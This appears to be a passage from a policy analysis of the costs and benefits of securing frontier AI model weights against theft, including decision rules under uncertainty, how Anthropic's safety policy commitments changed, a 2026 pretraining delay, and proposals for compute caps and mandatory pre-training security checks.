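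The gap is probably widest at the highest security levels. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) thinks companies' own incentives might take them to SL3 or SL4 but not to SL5. Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guesses SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, or about $10 billion a year for a company that spends $30 billion. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.2, that spending makes sense only if *L* is above $500 billion, and few companies could pay for losses on that scale even if a court ordered them to.

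Legal liability would make a developer bear more of *L*, as long as the victims could trace the harm to the theft and the company could pay for it. Insurers could add an incentive by offering lower premiums to developers with better security. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this possibility for frontier developers and reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. Those policies do little to improve the security of weights unless premiums depend on that security.

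A government could also pay part of the cost. With a subsidy of just over $0.3 billion, the developer in the example with a *p* of 20% would buy protection that saves other people $1.8 billion on average. Executives in Gordon and colleagues' 2015 survey thought cost sharing, grants and tax breaks would do the most to increase their spending. They said faster security clearances would do little, but AI companies may disagree because vetting is a bottleneck for SL5. Brundage favours publicly funded research on secure chips and software, which would lower *C* for every developer.

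### Could better security only move the theft elsewhere?

If one company is well protected, thieves may go to a less protected one. When British banks introduced chip cards with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but Böhme and Moore note that fraud at foreign cash machines and in sales without a physical card rose steeply. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* calls such a situation a "weakest target" game.

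Suppose that when one developer stops a thief, the thief has a 75% chance of stealing an equally dangerous model from a competitor instead. The higher level of protection still cuts that developer's risk by 20 percentage points, but it cuts the chance that any thief gets such a model by only 5 points. The threshold for society therefore rises from 5% to 20%. A developer can then spend more on protection than is worthwhile for society, even though the spending is worthwhile for the developer.

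This objection is strongest when several companies have similar models. If one company has a clear lead, a thief can't get the same model elsewhere, at least for some months. Displacement also makes a second company's security worth more once the first has improved its own, which gives companies a reason to coordinate. Anthropic uses a related argument about competitors to explain why it won't promise some safeguards alone.

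The harm from a theft also depends on who steals the model. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that keeping out weaker attackers is useful even if the most capable states can still steal the model. A state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, while a criminal group might sell it to anyone.

### When the inputs are guesses

Experts disagree widely in their estimates of both *p* and *L*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that they dispute both how an AI catastrophe might happen and the key numbers in any estimate of it. This disagreement makes such estimates hard to use for setting risk thresholds.

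However, the developer can often apply this rule without a precise estimate of *p* × *L*. With *C* at $0.5 billion and *r* at 0.2, it should buy if *p* × *L* is more than $2.5 billion, so it should buy whether the true figure is $10 billion or $100 billion. When the figure is close to $2.5 billion, a wrong decision costs little on average. At a *p* of 6%, for example, declining the purchase loses only $0.1 billion. The rule is least useful when the plausible range is wide and extends both below and above $2.5 billion. If *p* is 10% and *L* could be anywhere from $5 billion to $500 billion, *p* × *L* runs from $0.5 billion to $50 billion. Even then, the possible mistakes are unequal, because buying wastes $0.4 billion if the low figure is right, while not buying loses $9.5 billion if the high figure is right.

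Very large losses cause a different problem. If *L* is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000, and nearly every frontier run would qualify for nearly every security measure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites economic research on climate and other catastrophes which found that ordinary expected-value calculations break down under deep uncertainty, and that this justifies strong precaution. But strict security against theft can create other risks, such as delaying safety research or letting a less careful competitor take the lead. In the invented case, *p* × *r* is 2%, so the higher level of protection lowers the chance of the disaster by two percentage points. If it raises the chance of an equally bad disaster by more than that in other ways, it does more harm than good, however large *L* is.

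### Rules that need no probability

Some decision rules, such as maximin, don't use *p*. Under maximin, the developer chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If the developer accepts the estimates of theft risk, a dangerous model costs it $15 billion on average at the lower level and $5.5 billion at the higher one, including the extra cost of the higher level. The developer therefore chooses the higher level, as it would whenever *rL* is greater than *C*. This is the break-even rule with *p* set to 100%.

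But if the developer also refuses to put a probability on theft, maximin gives the opposite answer. A thief might succeed at either level, so the worst case is a loss of $50 billion at the lower level and $50.5 billion at the higher one. Under maximin, the developer should therefore not spend the extra $0.5 billion. Maximin is a poor guide to security because this one change reverses its answer.

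An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Buying the higher level has a regret of $0.5 billion if the model is harmless, and not buying has an average regret of $9.5 billion if the model is dangerous, so the developer buys. In general, the developer buys when *rL* is more than twice *C*, which is the same condition as the break-even rule with *p* at 50%. This is more cautious than most forecasts would justify, but the developer would still turn down protection that costs nearly as much as it could save.

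Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a middle course between using probabilities and ignoring them. The decision-maker gives each possible situation a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously to take it, and the weights don't have to add up to 1. They find that minimax regret still gives sensible results with such weights, while maximin often doesn't. In the invented case, if "harmless" has a weight of 1, the developer should buy once "dangerous" has a weight above 0.053. That figure equals the odds at the 5% threshold, so the developer still has to make much the same judgement as with probabilities.

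Their method helps more with dangers nobody has thought of. The developer can add a catch-all situation and set a limit on how bad it could be, without describing it or estimating its probability. Suppose the theft of a model with some unforeseen ability would cost at most $100 billion, and the developer gives this situation a weight of 0.03. The weighted regret from not buying is 0.03 × (0.2 × 100 − 0.5), or about $0.59 billion. This exceeds the $0.5 billion regret from buying unnecessarily, so the developer should buy even if it has ruled out every danger on its list. If the limit were $50 billion instead, the developer should not buy.

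The precautionary principle, which calls for protection against serious harms before anyone has proved them likely, needs a threshold too. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a version that requires low-cost measures to prevent suffering in any AI with a significant chance of being sentient. It objects that deep uncertainty can make it impossible to tell whether a particular AI meets the threshold. The same objection applies to a rule that a developer must secure any model it can't prove safe. The objection is weakest when the precaution costs little. Restricting access to the weights to people who need it makes sense even at a very low *p*, but a developer needs a better estimate before building a new data center.

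## What should happen when the required security will not be ready in time?

Security can be late even when a developer plans ahead. Suppose a developer orders protection that takes eighteen months to build, then brings its next training run forward. Pretraining will now start in month 6, and the developer expects a checkpoint in month 8 to have a dangerous ability, ten months before the protection is ready. The developer can delay the run, train a smaller model, isolate the run, go ahead with interim controls, or go ahead and argue that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway.

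### Ways to close the gap

Delaying the training run by ten months closes the whole gap, because until then there are no weights to steal. In the meantime, the developer can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. But a thief could still steal the methods from those experiments, and the delay helps only if staff use it to finish the protection.

Training a smaller model works if the developer knows how small it must be. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if a model scored just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. The reduction may have to be very large. Suppose the dangerous ability would appear two thirds of the way through the planned run. If the developer also allows a factor of 2 for measurement error and a factor of 5 for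 further training by a thief, the smaller run can use only a fifteenth of the planned effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the developer could have trained that model about fifteen months earlier, so it may gain little by training it now.

The 2025 policy also covered a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had them. Executives could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights and pause any other pretraining run that reached the same effective compute. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely, which was plausible because the standard did not aim to stop states from targeting the company. A quick substitute for SL4 is much harder to find, because stopping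 a state's hackers depends heavily on measures that are slow to put in place. Isolation may not be possible either, because a frontier pretraining run may not fit inside an enclave.

The argument about other companies is partly right. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of losing an equally dangerous model, and that a single theft does all the harm. The chance of at least one theft is 67%. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, that chance falls to 59%, a reduction of 8 percentage points rather than the 20 it would achieve if no other company were at risk. If securing the model costs an extra $0.5 billion and the theft of a dangerous model would cause a $50 billion loss, the break-even probability that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to about 12%. The protection would still be justified for many frontier runs. If all five companies secured their models, they would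 remove the entire 67% chance of theft, far more than five times 8 points, so companies that each count only their own contribution will do too little.

### How Anthropic's commitment changed

| Version of the policy | If the required security isn't ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training before the model needs more security than Anthropic has | Makes no difference, except in an extreme emergency |
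| May 2025 | Use interim measures of equal strength, or delete the weights and pause comparable runs | Anthropic may lower its requirements |
| Since February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations |

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. Its "containment measures", which were mostly security, had to be working before it trained a model that needed them. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that this "implicitly requires" temporary pauses in training. A footnote said that the danger from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too. According to GovAI, the only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about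 to cause a global catastrophe.

The second version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle from then on, though many people took the promise to pause as binding and the company did not correct them.

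Version 3 dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Some safeguards for more capable models, such as SL5, might also be impossible for one company to implement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive doubted that one company could slow down alone.

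The new policy presents this as a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones and loses its ability to do safety research. This is a weaker argument for neglecting theft than for neglecting other risks, because a company that keeps its lead by training a model it can't protect may lose that lead to whoever steals the weights. The example of SL5 also doesn't explain why Anthropic reduced SL4 to a recommendation. By Anthropic's own account, the old rule had pushed it to develop the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

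Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay if it must to do so. Neither promise applies when several companies have similar models and one of them is careless, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy.

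In that situation, the company can go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. It must then publicly describe how it compares with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board must approve, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

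GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3 at first but came to favor it, because they preferred openness about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. They still worry that a company report of unacceptable risk will cause less alarm than a pause would have, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

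In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even where none of the remaining promises applied. Seven months later, it took a step close to such a pause.

### The delay announced in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time, and it delayed mainly to gain time to improve both. (Alignment means getting a model to act on its developer's intentions and values.) Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

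*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had tightened internal security too, to make its models harder to steal. The reassignments may do more for security than the delay, because the employees already reassigned will stay in their new work indefinitely.

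Some news reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), described the decision as a delayed release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its misuse filters, and had limited internal use of one model. The difference matters for theft because a company that delays a release has finished weights in storage, while one that delays pretraining has not yet created them.

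Amodei doesn't name a security level in the passage. Six weeks is long enough to take quick measures or finish a nearly ready system, but not to construct a secure building. So the delay helps most if Anthropic had started the slow work long before, and outsiders can't tell whether it had.

The policy probably did not oblige Anthropic to wait. Its promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company may postpone a run without being bound to, but nothing obliges Anthropic to do so next time.

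### Two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one run and continued its research. Its staff can test new methods on smaller models until January and then use the best ones in the delayed run. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland predicts that if the company kept the wait in place throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly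 all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Lifland's estimate of two to three days is for how much the delay slows capabilities, but Anthropic's stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment. The security team gains the full six weeks for the next model, since there is no checkpoint to steal until pretraining starts. The gain for later models is closer to Lifland's estimate. If a model that can automate AI research arrives three days later, the team has three more days to prepare security for it, plus whatever the reassigned staff achieve. A delay like this can fix a security shortfall on one run, but it does little for a company whose security is always a year behind its models.

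If Lifland is roughly right, the delay also reduces Anthropic's lead by much less than Amodei suggested. At least for a delay of a few weeks, that weakens the argument that a company can't risk waiting alone. Anthropic will sell its next model later than planned, but investors did not seem worried. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although one day's share price is poor evidence of a delay's financial cost.

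### Can outsiders check a delay?

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be about to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose the announcement if it were a sham. A third pointed out that moving researchers away from building models is a sacrifice, which makes the announcement harder to dismiss as an empty gesture.

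A cluster can draw about the same power in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, so its electricity use would not be enough to tell which one a company is running. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report what they use their chips for and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such disclosures, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

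Audited reports could show that no large pretraining run took place in December, but somebody has to inspect the security itself to confirm that the weights are better protected. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators might be able to confirm both the delay and the improvements, if the company lets them publish what they find.

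Other critics accept the delay but think it is far from enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company pushes others to race while encouraging them to be careful. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

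### A security check before training

Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a possible federal law. A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks, including security risks, each time it started training one or using one internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

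The start of training is a much better checkpoint for weight security than release. But a company that doesn't learn until then that its protection is inadequate has only the options described above. Most of the rule's benefit would come earlier, because the risk that the government will block a run after they have bought the chips would give companies a reason to build protection in time. To do that, they would need to know the required security level well in advance.

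Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes a related approach, in which auditors can halt a company's development if it fails to convince them that it can deploy a model safely. Westover objects that this slows development only when danger is already close. Thieves could also steal new algorithms from a poorly secured company that never built a dangerous model. Westover also expects auditors to approve weak arguments, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

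The last objection applies less to theft than to alignment. An auditor can hire skilled attackers to test a company's defences, or count the people who can read the weights. Disputes would remain at the higher security levels, where RAND's experts disagreed about which measures are enough.

Westover's colleagues Larsen and Dean would limit research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. That would cover two thirds of the eighteen months security teams need for a new building. The cap also wouldn't require anyone to judge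 whether a particular model was safe enough.

However, a cap doesn't make a company spend that year on security. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on compute but prefers blocking unsafe runs, because this gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. A cap could be combined with a security requirement, so that companies have more time and must use it to improve their security. Lifland prefers caps but agrees that the government should be able to block training, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

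### How others have responded

OpenAI has also proposed slowing down, through the common limits based on loss that Pachocki described. Developers would first have to agree on those limits, so the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to postponing a run on its own. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models and algorithms to steal.

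The US government has taken smaller steps. Amodei credits a White House accord with encouraging outside evaluators across the industry, and welcomes a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither step, as he describes it, would stop a company from training a model it can't protect. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has promised to make AI regulation a priority for the party's new majority. In Europe, the Code of Practice leaves each company to judge whether its risks are low enough to continue development.

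Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can slow down despite competition from China, which opponents of a slowdown often cite. The paper's reason is that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. That advantage doesn't protect one American company from another, so a developer that needs a ten-month delay would still have reason to want the same security requirement for its rivals.
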